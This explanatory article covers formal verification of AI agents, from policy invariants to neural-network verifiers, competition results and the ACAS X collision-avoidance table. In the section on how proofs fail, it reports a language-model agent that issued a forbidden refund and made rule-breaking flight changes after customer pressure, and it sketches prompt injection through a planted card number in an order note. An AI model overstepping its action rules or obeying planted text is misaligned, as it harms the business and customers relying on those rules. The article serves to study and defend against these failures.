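# Whether formal verification can extend from an agent's policy to the neural network behind it and the tools it calls

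## What a proof about an agent's policy covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a proof that a computer checks, that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Engineers have applied it to chip designs, train-control protocols and operating systems. An AI agent is harder to verify because a trained neural network, today often a language model, produces its actions, and ordinary software then carries them out, for example by sending a message, changing a booking or paying out money. A proof can show that the agent's decision rules never lead to a forbidden state, but whether the running agent also avoids such states depends on the network that produces its actions and the tools that perform them.

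### Proof and testing

Testing a system on some inputs can reveal a fault, but it can't rule out faults on the inputs nobody tried. Verification starts with a specification, which states exactly what property is to be proved, and covers the whole set of inputs at once.

For ordinary software, proofs can extend from a specification through the source code to the binary. seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program of an operating system), has machine-checked proofs that do this for its C code. Its developers report no functional defects in the roughly 10,000 verified lines since they completed the main proof in 2009. Over the same period, they found small defects in every kind of unverified material around those lines: boot code and assumptions about the compiler and the hardware.

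A proof's trusted base is everything it assumes that must be right for the guarantee to hold. The trusted base of the seL4 kernel, listed in the project's *What the Proofs Assume*, includes about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of boot code, hardware that works to specification, and devices that do not overwrite the kernel's memory. A proof could in principle cover some of these items, but some assumption about the physical world will always remain and need validation by other means.

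Language models have begun to write such proofs themselves. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes a project by Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem in which the model Claude proved that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries do not crash under stated conditions. Claude also uncovered faults, including one in an image decoder that ordinary testing had missed for years and that appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. The proofs cover only the stated properties and inputs, for single-threaded programs in a modelled Linux environment.

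Testing is even weaker for learned systems. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) argues that showing a self-driving car is safe through statistics alone would take an unrealistic amount of driving. Even after a slight change to the car, its makers would have to start collecting data again.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017, first circulated in 2016) describes a verifier as a procedure with three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ. The verifier returns yes or no, and a no normally comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that violates Φ. For a circuit or a C program, S is known exactly. With machine learning, all three inputs are hard to define. A network with thousands of parameters is hard to model even after training stops,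 nobody can list every relevant variable of rush-hour traffic, and nobody has a formal definition of "recognises a pedestrian". The paper recommends stating the property for the whole system, such as that the car keeps a minimum distance from other objects, and leaving the learned component without an exact specification. This makes Φ easy to write, but somebody then has to connect a property of the whole system to a network inside it.

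### Two things called "policy"

Writers on agents use the word "policy" in two senses. A decision policy is the function that gives the action, or the set of permitted actions, for each situation an agent can be in. In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020), for example, a neural network computes the agent's "action policy", which maps each state of the environment to an action. Action rules are written or formal constraints on what an agent may do, and businesses usually mean these by "policy". *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) presents a method for turning an agent's written instructions into action rules in the Cedar policy language, which a program outside the model then enforces.

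The two senses of "policy" coincide when the rules are formal and complete enough to yield a list of permitted actions for every situation. Otherwise, a proof about one establishes little about the other, and the research communities that study them have stayed separate. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the plans of language-model agents. It excluded work on verifying neural networks unless that work dealt with agent plans, and rejected three papers for this reason at the full-text stage.

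Suppose a shop runs an agent that issues refunds under two action rules: refund only to the original card, and only after the customer confirms. Each confirmation covers one payment. These rules simplify those in two benchmarks. *τ-bench* (2024), a test suite for customer-service agents, requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before the agent cancels, modifies, returns or exchanges an order. Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), adds that the refund for a returned order must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card.

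Several layers separate these rules from the money. The network takes in the conversation and some order records and produces an output. A program around the network reads that output and issues a tool call, a structured request for outside software to do something, such as "refund order 17 to card X". The tool, in this case a payment service, acts on the request. The last layer is the environment, which includes the bank, the order database, and the customer, who may change their mind. A fault can occur in any layer even when the layers above it work correctly.

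A proof about an abstract model applies to a concrete system only if the system refines the model, meaning that the model allows everything the system does. Refinement is not automatic, even in work by specialists. FlashProve, an Anthropic prototype that produces cryptographic evidence that a particular model generated a particular reply, exists as a paper, a protocol with machine-checked proofs, and running code. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team does not promise that the three agree, and a person has to read the formal statements to find out.

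### The rule by which a proof carries over

For a single order, the refund agent's world fits into four states.

| State | Meaning | Permitted actions | Possible next states in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | No valid confirmation, nothing paid | Ask for confirmation | Open, Confirmed |
| | | Do nothing | Open |
| Confirmed | The customer has said yes, nothing paid | Refund to the original card | Refunded, or Confirmed if the bank declines |
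| | | Do nothing | Confirmed, or Open if the customer withdraws |
| Refunded | One confirmed payment, to the original card | Do nothing | Refunded |
| Breach | Money on another card, or a payment that no confirmation covers | (none) | (not needed) |

Write I for the set of safe states, here Open, Confirmed and Refunded. Write P(s) for the actions permitted in state s, and M(s, a) for the set of states that can follow, according to the model, when the agent takes action a in s. M includes what the tool may do and what the customer or the bank may do in the meantime. The proof about the rules then consists of one condition:

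for every s in I and every a in P(s), M(s, a) ⊆ I.

Checking this by hand in the table takes a minute. The five pairs of a safe state and a permitted action have eight possible results between them, and none is Breach. A set of states that permitted steps never leave is called an invariant.

So far the proof concerns a table. It carries over to the real agent if the agent starts in I and two premises hold:

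1. The network premise: whenever the real state s is in I, the action that the network produces lies in P(s).
2. The tool premise: whatever really happens after a permitted action a in a safe state s is among the modelled results M(s, a).

The proof is by induction over steps. Let sₜ and aₜ be the real state and action at step t. The state s₀ is in I by assumption. Suppose that sₜ is in I. Then aₜ is in P(sₜ) by the network premise, and sₜ₊₁ is in M(sₜ, aₜ) by the tool premise. All of M(sₜ, aₜ) is inside I by the condition on the model, so sₜ₊₁ is in I. The real state therefore stays in I for as long as the agent runs.

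The network may do anything in states outside I, because a run that satisfies the premises never reaches them. P(s) must also contain at least one action for every s in I, or the agent will at some point have no permitted move. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), which restricts a learning agent to provably safe actions, makes this an explicit assumption. The refund agent meets this condition easily because doing nothing is always safe for it, which isn't true of a car at speed. The rule covers only safety, so an agent that never refunds anybody satisfies it.

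*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) proves a theorem of this form for networks that control physical machines. Its running example is a car following another car. The car is always permitted to brake fully, but other accelerations are permitted only when a formula about distance and relative speed holds. Given a proof that these permitted actions prevent collisions, the method derives a condition on the network's output. A separate verifier then searches for a state inside the invariant where the network violates the condition. If no such state exists, the car never hits the one in front, however long the trip. The method proves the network premise but assumes the equations of motion, which contain the counterpart of the tool premise.

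An invariant makes it much easier to verify an agent's behaviour over many steps. The agent and its environment form a closed loop, which is hard to analyse directly. Akintunde and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every loop of this kind with a neural agent, whether it eventually reaches a given condition. The question becomes decidable when the number of steps is fixed, but the running time grows quickly. In their aircraft example, the fastest version of their method needed about 0.6 seconds for one step and between 545 and 797 seconds for six. Once somebody supplies I and P, the network needs to be checked only for a single step, from input to output, and induction extends the result to all later steps. The hard part is finding a suitable I, though decades of control theory have already done much of that work for cars and aircraft.

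A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. The carry-over rule depends on soundness. An incomplete verifier will, at worst, leave a safe network without a proof.

### How the result fails

Suppose the order is in state Confirmed and the network selects a refund to a different card. That action is not in P(Confirmed), so the check of the table did not cover it, and the real next state is Breach. The agent has broken the rules even though the rules and the proof about them were correct.

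*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) reports a run very close to this. In a τ²-Bench retail task, a customer wanted to return a tablet and have $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard, although the customer had paid with a gift card. The model had already read the order record, which showed the gift card, but it still offered the Mastercard refund, obtained the customer's yes, and issued the call. The call was well formed, and the Mastercard did belong to the customer. A check outside the model compared the refund's destination with the payment history and blocked the call. The confirmation rule gave no protection, because the customer had asked for the forbidden refund and said yes when the model repeated it. *LedgerAgent* also reports that, in the airline tasks, the agent often made flight changes that the rules forbid after a customer pushed back. Prompt injection, which is text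 planted in material that a model reads and then follows as an instruction, can have a similar effect. A line in an order note with a new card number might be enough.

Now suppose the network requests one refund to the original card in state Confirmed, as permitted. The payment service is slow to answer, some component sends the request again, and the bank books both payments. One confirmation has produced two payments, so the order is in Breach, a state that M(Confirmed, refund) does not contain. No examination of the network would have revealed this. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) made the more general point that no earlier method for safe learning gives a formal guarantee once reality departs from the assumed model of the environment.

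A less obvious failure lies between these two: the agent's records may not match the real state. Suppose the payment goes through but the reply gets lost. The real state is Refunded, but the agent's records still read Confirmed, a state in which the policy permits the refund that it forbids in Refunded. The network premise is about the real state s, so it implicitly requires the agent to read that state correctly. Fulton and colleagues list this first among three assumptions they found behind proofs about physical systems: the designer has a symbolic description of the state of the world, knows which actions every agent might take, and can predict their effects. A car's camera, for example, has to find the stop sign before any theorem about stopping distance applies. The design of Uddin and colleagues partly remedies the problem for the refund agent by updating its record of the world only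 after a fresh read of the database, never just because the agent has made a call.

The network premise can be proved about the network itself or enforced from outside. One method of proof is bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, limits that the outputs cannot exceed for any input in a set. Outside enforcement uses a tool-call gate, a program that allows or denies each tool call before it runs. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) goes furthest with enforcement from outside. It proves that the surrounding software emits only permitted effects whatever action the model returns, which removes the model from the trusted base. The proof assumes that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the modelled interface.

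The premise about tools is usually written as a tool contract, which states what must hold before a call and what will hold afterwards. Writing "after this call, exactly one payment has been made" into a contract does not ensure that the payment service behaves that way. *Soteria* (2026), a system that verifies an agent's plan before any tool runs, lists the faithfulness of its contracts among its limitations.

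## Proving that a small network meets the policy's requirement

The network premise is that in every safe state, the network produces a permitted action. When a network has only a few inputs, each with a physical meaning such as a distance or a speed, a verifier can often prove this directly from the trained weights. Somebody must first turn "permitted action" into a condition on the network's output, and the resulting proof must then be compatible with the proof about the world.

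### From a safe car to one inequality

In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) carry out the whole argument on a small example. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while a cross-wind pushes it sideways, and the aim is to prove that it never leaves the road. At each time step the wind speed changes by at most 1, and a sensor measures the car's sideways position with an error of at most 0.25. A neural network takes the current reading x and the previous reading y and outputs c(x, y), the change in the car's sideways velocity.

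Vehicle, the tool that the paper introduces, divides this task between two kinds of software. In an interactive theorem prover, a person builds a proof and the computer checks each step. Here it shows that the car stays on the road provided its controller satisfies one inequality:

for all x and y with |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, |c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

A network verifier called Marabou then proves the inequality for the trained network, so the theorem prover never has to handle the network's weights. Marabou's proof doesn't involve the wind.

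A little algebra shows where the numbers come from. Write p for the car's position, v for its sideways velocity, w for the wind speed and e for the sensor error. In the model, pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + vₜ + wₜ₊₁, after which the network's output is added to the velocity. Substituting one step into the next gives

pₜ₊₂ = (c(x, y) + 2x − y) − 2eₜ₊₁ + eₜ + d,

where x and y are the readings at steps t+1 and t, and d is the latest shift in the wind. The inequality keeps the bracket below 1.25 in size, the sensor errors add at most 0.75, and the wind adds at most 1. The total is less than 3, half the width of the road. If the car is on the road at two successive steps, both readings are within 3.25 of the centre, so the inequality applies and the car is still on the road at the next step. By induction it stays there however long the journey lasts.

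In terms of the carry-over rule, the permitted actions are the velocity changes within 1.25 of y − 2x. The formula y − 2x would itself be a safe controller, so the network's purpose is to serve other goals, such as a smoother ride, within that 2.5-wide band. Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy. They see the wider challenge as designing systems whose safety-critical properties can be proved while the networks remain free to optimise everything else.

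Networks learn best from inputs on a standard scale, so the surrounding program converts each reading x from metres to (x + 4)/8. The range from −3.25 to 3.25 becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625. If a and b are the scaled readings, Marabou has to search for inputs where 16a − 8b + c ≤ 2.75, and then for inputs where 16a − 8b + c ≥ 5.25. If no such inputs exist, the inequality holds. Anyone who writes these queries by hand, separately from the theorem in metres, can make a mistake that neither Marabou nor the theorem prover will detect. Daggitt and colleagues call this missing link between the queries and the theorem the embedding gap. Vehicle closes it by compiling a single specification, written in metres, into Marabou's queries, the theorem prover's statement and a loss function for training. Training with that loss function helps the network satisfy the inequality but doesn't guarantee it, so Marabou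 still has to check the trained network.

The theorem prover accepts Marabou's answer without checking it, so the proof depends on both Vehicle and Marabou being correct. It also assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers. Vehicle stores a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the network file, and the proof no longer passes if anyone retrains the network. The alternative is to do everything inside the theorem prover, but the largest network anyone had verified that way had a few hundred neurons.

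*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) repeats the car proof in four theorem provers and then applies the method to a network that sets drug doses. The network takes five inputs (the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white-cell count, age and weight), has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and outputs the next dose. The current concentration plus the peak that the new dose would cause on its own must not exceed a safe limit. Marabou proved that the trained network meets this condition. A proof of about 1,200 lines in the prover Rocq shows that a network that always meets it never causes an overdose, at any moment and after any number of doses. The Rocq proof treats the body as a single compartment of blood and assumes that each dose has passed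 its peak before the next one.

Teuber and colleagues had already proved safety for unlimited time, but they connected the proof about the network to the proof about the physics by hand. With Vehicle, the computer makes that connection too. The main alternative is to compute, step by step, which states the whole loop can reach. According to Daggitt and colleagues, such tools rarely get beyond a few hundred steps.

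### How a verifier bounds a network's output

A typical small network alternates two operations. A linear layer turns its input x into Wx + b, where training has fixed the weights W and b, and then the ReLU function replaces every negative number with zero. Proving a property requires bounds on the output that hold for the whole input set. Marabou encodes the network and the property as linear constraints and splits the problem into cases where necessary. Most of the fastest verifiers use bound propagation instead. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes its main variants.

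The cheapest is interval bound propagation. For every number in the network, the verifier keeps a lower limit l and an upper limit u. A linear layer transforms them as follows:

new lower limit = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

new upper limit = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

Here W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, both with zeros elsewhere. A negative weight turns a large input into a small output, so the formula for the lower limit uses u. Applying ReLU to both limits gives the limits on its output.

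Interval propagation is sound, but it doesn't track how different numbers in a layer depend on the same inputs. For example, let x₁ and x₂ be inputs between −1 and 1, and let h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and z = h₁ + h₂. Interval propagation gives the range [−2, 2] for both h₁ and h₂, and therefore [−4, 4] for z. But h₁ and h₂ can't both be 2, because the first requires x₂ = 1 and the second requires x₂ = −1. If a method keeps h₁ and h₂ as linear expressions in the inputs, x₂ cancels, leaving z = 2x₁ and the exact range [−2, 2].

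The car's controller has the same problem on a larger scale. Any network that satisfies the inequality has outputs close to y − 2x, which ranges from −9.75 to 9.75 over the input range. Interval arithmetic bounds c(x, y) and 2x − y separately and adds the limits, so the upper limit on their sum is above 18, but the proof needs a limit of 1.25. This method could succeed only if the verifier first split the input range into many small boxes.

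ReLU is not linear, so a linear expression can't pass through it unchanged. The method CROWN encloses it between two straight lines. If a neuron's input h lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

λh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. If h cannot be negative, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and if h cannot be positive the result is zero, so neither case needs an approximation. CROWN starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU by one of its lines, until it has bounded the output above and below by linear expressions in the original inputs.

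Adding ReLUs to the example gives z = ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂). The true range of z is [0, 2], but intervals give [0, 4]. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is h/2 + 1, so z ≤ (h₁ + h₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. The lower line gives z ≥ λ(h₁ + h₂) = 2λx₁ ≥ −2λ. Setting the slope λ to 1 gives a lower bound of −2, and setting it to 0 gives the exact minimum, 0.

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can search for the best one. α-CROWN gives each neuron its own slope and adjusts them all by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights. In the example, it would arrive at a slope of 0. In a larger network, the best slope for each neuron depends on how later layers use its output.

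Suppose the property to be proved is z ≤ 2.5. It is true, but the upper limit of 3 doesn't establish it, and better slopes don't help. Branch and bound splits the problem according to the sign of one neuron's input:

- If h₁ < 0, the first ReLU gives zero, so z ≤ h₂/2 + 1 ≤ 2.
- If h₁ ≥ 0, the upper limit is still 3, so the verifier splits again on h₂. When h₂ ≥ 0, z = 2x₁, and when h₂ < 0, z = x₁ + x₂. Neither exceeds 2.

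Three cases complete the proof. All of these methods are sound but incomplete without branching. Branching makes a verifier for ReLU networks complete, because in the worst case the verifier can keep splitting until every neuron's sign is fixed and the network is linear in each case. α,β-CROWN, the most successful tool of this kind, computes bounds for thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

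### What the proofs cost

A network with n neurons of undetermined sign can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount that the paper introducing Reluplex, an early verifier, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof translates a standard logic problem into a network. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three variables. No known algorithm avoids exponential time on the hardest instances. Verifiers do much better in practice when the input set is small, because most neurons then keep the same sign throughout the set and don't need to be split into cases.

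That result concerns a single pass through the network, which is all the verifier has to check once it has an invariant. Without an invariant, it has to check the closed loop. Akintunde and colleagues showed that, even for a fixed number of steps, this problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

Memory is a more immediate limit. Standard implementations of bound propagation need the network's weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds to fit on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to spread them over two, using two techniques from large-model training. The first splits both weights and coefficients, and it cut peak memory from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB for a network with a single, very wide hidden layer. But in deeper networks their implementation falls back on intervals for some neurons, and the bounds deteriorate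 quickly. In a six-layer digit-recognition network, some bounds moved by more than 700. The second technique stores the weights in pieces and reassembles one layer at a time. It kept every bound bit-for-bit identical and cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks.

That saving disappeared once branch and bound began, because the verifier then has to store slopes for the neurons in every open case. In one digit network, the weights took up about 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB. Peak memory was 1,537 MB on a single GPU and 1,541 MB on each GPU when two were used. A small vision transformer with 0.3 MB of weights needed 1,020 MB on each GPU. Having enough memory to hold a larger model's weights would therefore not be enough to verify it.

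### What verifiers can prove in 2026

The best public measure of the field is VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 instances (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It also won in 2025, against the six other tools listed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

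Vibecheck placed second in 2026, solving 3,108 instances. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Writing a competitive verifier evidently takes much less work than it used to, even if the underlying problem has not become easier.

The overall rate hides large differences between benchmarks, partly because nearly a third of the instances involve sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The table shows the winner's results on some of them.

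| Benchmark | Parameters | Property | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | The controlled system is stable within a given region | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | The system obeys its constraints and stays in the safe set | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is correct for a range of encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
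| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | The class is the same throughout a box around a sentence's variants | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | The label survives small changes to the pixels | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives small changes to the pixels | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | The label survives small changes to the pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
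| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to some or all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The largest network, VGGNet-16, has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet the winner proved all 18 of its properties. Some of those properties vary only one pixel of the image, so most of the network's neurons can change only slightly. The transformers are harder because they contain operations such as attention, which are more difficult to enclose between straight lines than ReLU. Their designers made them shallow and narrow to make verification more feasible.

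For an agent's policy, the kind of property matters more than the size of the network. Most of the image benchmarks test local robustness, meaning that the network gives the same answer for all inputs close to one chosen example. Proving this doesn't establish the network premise, which covers every safe state, because the proof applies only to inputs near that example. The safety certificate benchmark comes closest to the premise. It covers a control system's entire bounded state space and includes the condition that the system never leaves its safe set. The tools do well on this benchmark, but its systems have only two to six state variables.

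Conditions that come from physics are often non-linear. Stopping distance, for example, grows with the square of speed. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) listed non-linear conditions as an open problem in *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, because the solvers that Vehicle could use accepted only linear ones. The competition's 2026 specification format allows non-linear conditions, and α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances of a new non-linear benchmark on adaptive cruise control, 34 of them with proofs.

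Even for robustness, proofs cover only some of the inputs a network classifies correctly. One network from the competition, trained to be verifiable, correctly classifies 83.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images. α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% stay correct when every pixel may change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 steps, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%.

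The competition also gives reason for caution about the verifiers' soundness. Ladner and colleagues count at least one incorrect result for eight of the 13 tools. Incorrect results include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate had 955 and was affected by a late bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, the winner had one, and Vibecheck had none. The winner's error came on a benchmark whose designers plant counterexamples that standard attacks miss.

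The true number of false proofs could be higher. The organisers can test a counterexample by running the network on it, but they mark a claimed proof incorrect only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. For example, SobolBox relies on sampling and optimisation, and its positive results are unsound according to its own description. It still reported 204 properties as proved, and only two of all its results were marked incorrect.

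The tools disagreed most on the vision transformers. One tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. But the benchmark's designers had already removed the images on which an attack succeeded, and they warn that the remaining ones may not expose an unsound verifier. ACT also had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, so its 200 proofs need independent confirmation. As a long-term remedy, the organisers propose requiring each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. That would also remove the network verifier from Vehicle's trusted base.

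### When nobody has supplied an invariant

So far, a person has supplied the invariant that the network must satisfy. Researchers in automated planning often verify learned policies without a known invariant. They use a method called predicate abstraction, which groups states by a list of true-or-false statements, such as "the car is more than 2 metres left of the centre" and "the car is moving left". Each combination of values forms one abstract state, which may stand for infinitely many real ones.

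For each pair of abstract states A and B, a solver looks for a real state in A from which the network's chosen action leads into B. If the solver finds one, the method draws an arrow from A to B. If no path of arrows leads from a starting state to an unsafe one, the policy is safe, and the abstract states reachable from the start form an invariant. If a path does lead to an unsafe state, the real system may still be unable to follow it, since each arrow can rely on a different real state. The method then adds statements that separate those real states and tries again.

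This automates the hardest part of the proof, but each possible transition between abstract states requires a query about the network, and the number of abstract states can double with every added statement. The resulting invariant is also specific to one network, whereas the car's inequality applies to any controller, so after retraining only the inequality needs to be checked again.

Another way to reduce the computation is to replace the network with a simpler model. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the distance is below 20 metres, and gives a fixed output at the end of each branch. Each branch covers a box in the input space, so a verifier can check a single tree completely by going through its branches. A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees. Verifying an ensemble is still NP-hard in the worst case, because boxes from different trees can overlap in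 a vast number of combinations. In practice, ensembles are often much easier to verify than networks, because the solver can quickly rule out combinations of boxes that don't overlap. Trees and ensembles suit policies whose inputs are a modest number of named quantities. A tree could decide from the fields of an order record whether to permit a refund, but another program would have to interpret the customer's messages.

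## The aircraft collision-avoidance table and the networks that replaced it

Engineers trained one well-studied group of neural networks to reproduce a table of advice for avoiding mid-air collisions, so these networks have a list of correct answers, which most learned policies lack. The table comes from ACAS X, a family of systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has developed to succeed the one on today's large airliners. Researchers have since examined the table, single outputs of the networks, and whole simulated encounters in which the networks steer an aircraft.

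ACAS X issues an advisory when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near the aircraft carrying the system, the ownship. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, issues advisories to climb, descend or refrain from either. ACAS Xu, the version for drones, also issues horizontal advisories, which are weak left or right (1.5 degrees per second), strong left or right (3 degrees per second), and "clear of conflict", which requires no action.

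The designers modelled an encounter as a series of one-second steps with uncertain outcomes. A near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a large penalty, and each alert carries a small one. They used dynamic programming to score every advisory at every point on a grid of situations. In flight, the system interpolates between grid points and issues the advisory with the best score. The horizontal table for ACAS Xu takes up more than 2 GB even after heavy thinning. For comparison, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites a current flight-management computer with 512 MB of memory.

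### What the proof about the table covers

The table has too many entries for a theorem prover to handle directly, so Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues proved a theorem about a rule and then compared the table with that rule (*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2015). For each vertical advisory, they worked out a safe region, meaning the positions and speeds from which following that advisory cannot lead to a collision.

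Take the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches that rate. The lowest path this allows is a parabola followed by a straight line. Let a be the acceleration, v the present vertical speed and u the advised one, with speeds measured relative to the intruder. After t seconds the lowest path has reached the height

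n(t) = vt + at²/2 until the speed reaches u, and n(t) = ut − (u − v)²/(2a) from then on.

An intruder at horizontal distance r and relative height h, closing at speed c, is in the safe region if, at every future time t, it is either more than 500 feet from the ownship horizontally (|r − ct| > 500) or more than 100 feet below the ownship's height n(t) (h < n(t) − 100).

*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the safety theorem in a compact form:

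(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)\*] nocol

L means the advisory in force is safe for the present positions and speeds. The program in square brackets either chooses a new advisory that satisfies L or keeps the old one, then sets the acceleration and lets both aircraft move. The star means the program may repeat any number of times. If L holds at the start, no collision ever follows. In terms of the carry-over rule, the safe states are those in which the current advisory satisfies L, and the permitted actions are to keep it or switch to another that satisfies L.

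Jeannin and colleagues proved the theorem in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which automates part of this work, reports that the proof took hundreds of hours of human effort. The proof assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) later extended the safe regions to an intruder that makes its own decisions.

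The comparison with the table covered all 648,591,384,375 grid points. If pilots take three seconds to react, then at 97.7% of the points either the table's advisory was safe or no available advisory would have passed the test. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table's advisory failed although another would have passed. In one such case, the ownship was climbing and would have crossed the intruder's altitude in time, but the table advised it not to climb, which put it on a collision course. A poor estimate of horizontal timing caused the error, and the ACAS X team then began to improve that estimate.

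Many of the 15 billion points are less alarming than this one, because in the test the pilot follows the advisory forever, while the real system can strengthen or reverse it a second later. In a longer paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), the group allowed for one later correction, and the number of failures fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how the pilot responds.

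So the theorem covers the rule, which the table breaks at some points. Even where the table follows the rule, the researchers call their comparison a thorough test and "not a verification", because it does not check the values interpolated between grid points. The comparison also covers the vertical table for airliners, whereas the best-known networks replaced a horizontal table for drones.

### Ten properties of single outputs

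To save memory, engineers trained 45 networks to reproduce the table of an early ACAS Xu prototype, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and outputs a score for each of the five advisories. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Together the networks need less than 3 MB.

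*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a verifier built with these networks as the test case. The verifier extends the simplex method for systems of linear inequalities. It lets a neuron temporarily violate the ReLU rule while searching for a counterexample, tries to repair the violation, and splits the problem into cases only when repeated repairs fail. The table gives the results for seven of the ten properties the paper tests.

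| Property | Networks tested | Proved | Counterexample | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | 42 for each | 0 | 0 |
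| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises "strong right" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the network advises that again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Reluplex proved the three remaining properties, each on one network. The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours, though today's verifiers are much faster, as the competition results show. The specification was wrong for the second row, where the 35 counterexamples turned out to be acceptable behaviour because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. Reluplex also used floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues state that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness.

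Even if every one of these proofs is correct, together they don't prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision. One property is that the network never answers "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. This leaves open which way the aircraft turns, whether it turns sharply enough, and what the network will advise a second later, when the intruder is no longer directly ahead. The inequality for the car on the straight road also concerned a single output, but it was derived from the car's motion. The ten aircraft properties have no such derivation; they describe sensible advice in selected situations, and no invariant connects them.

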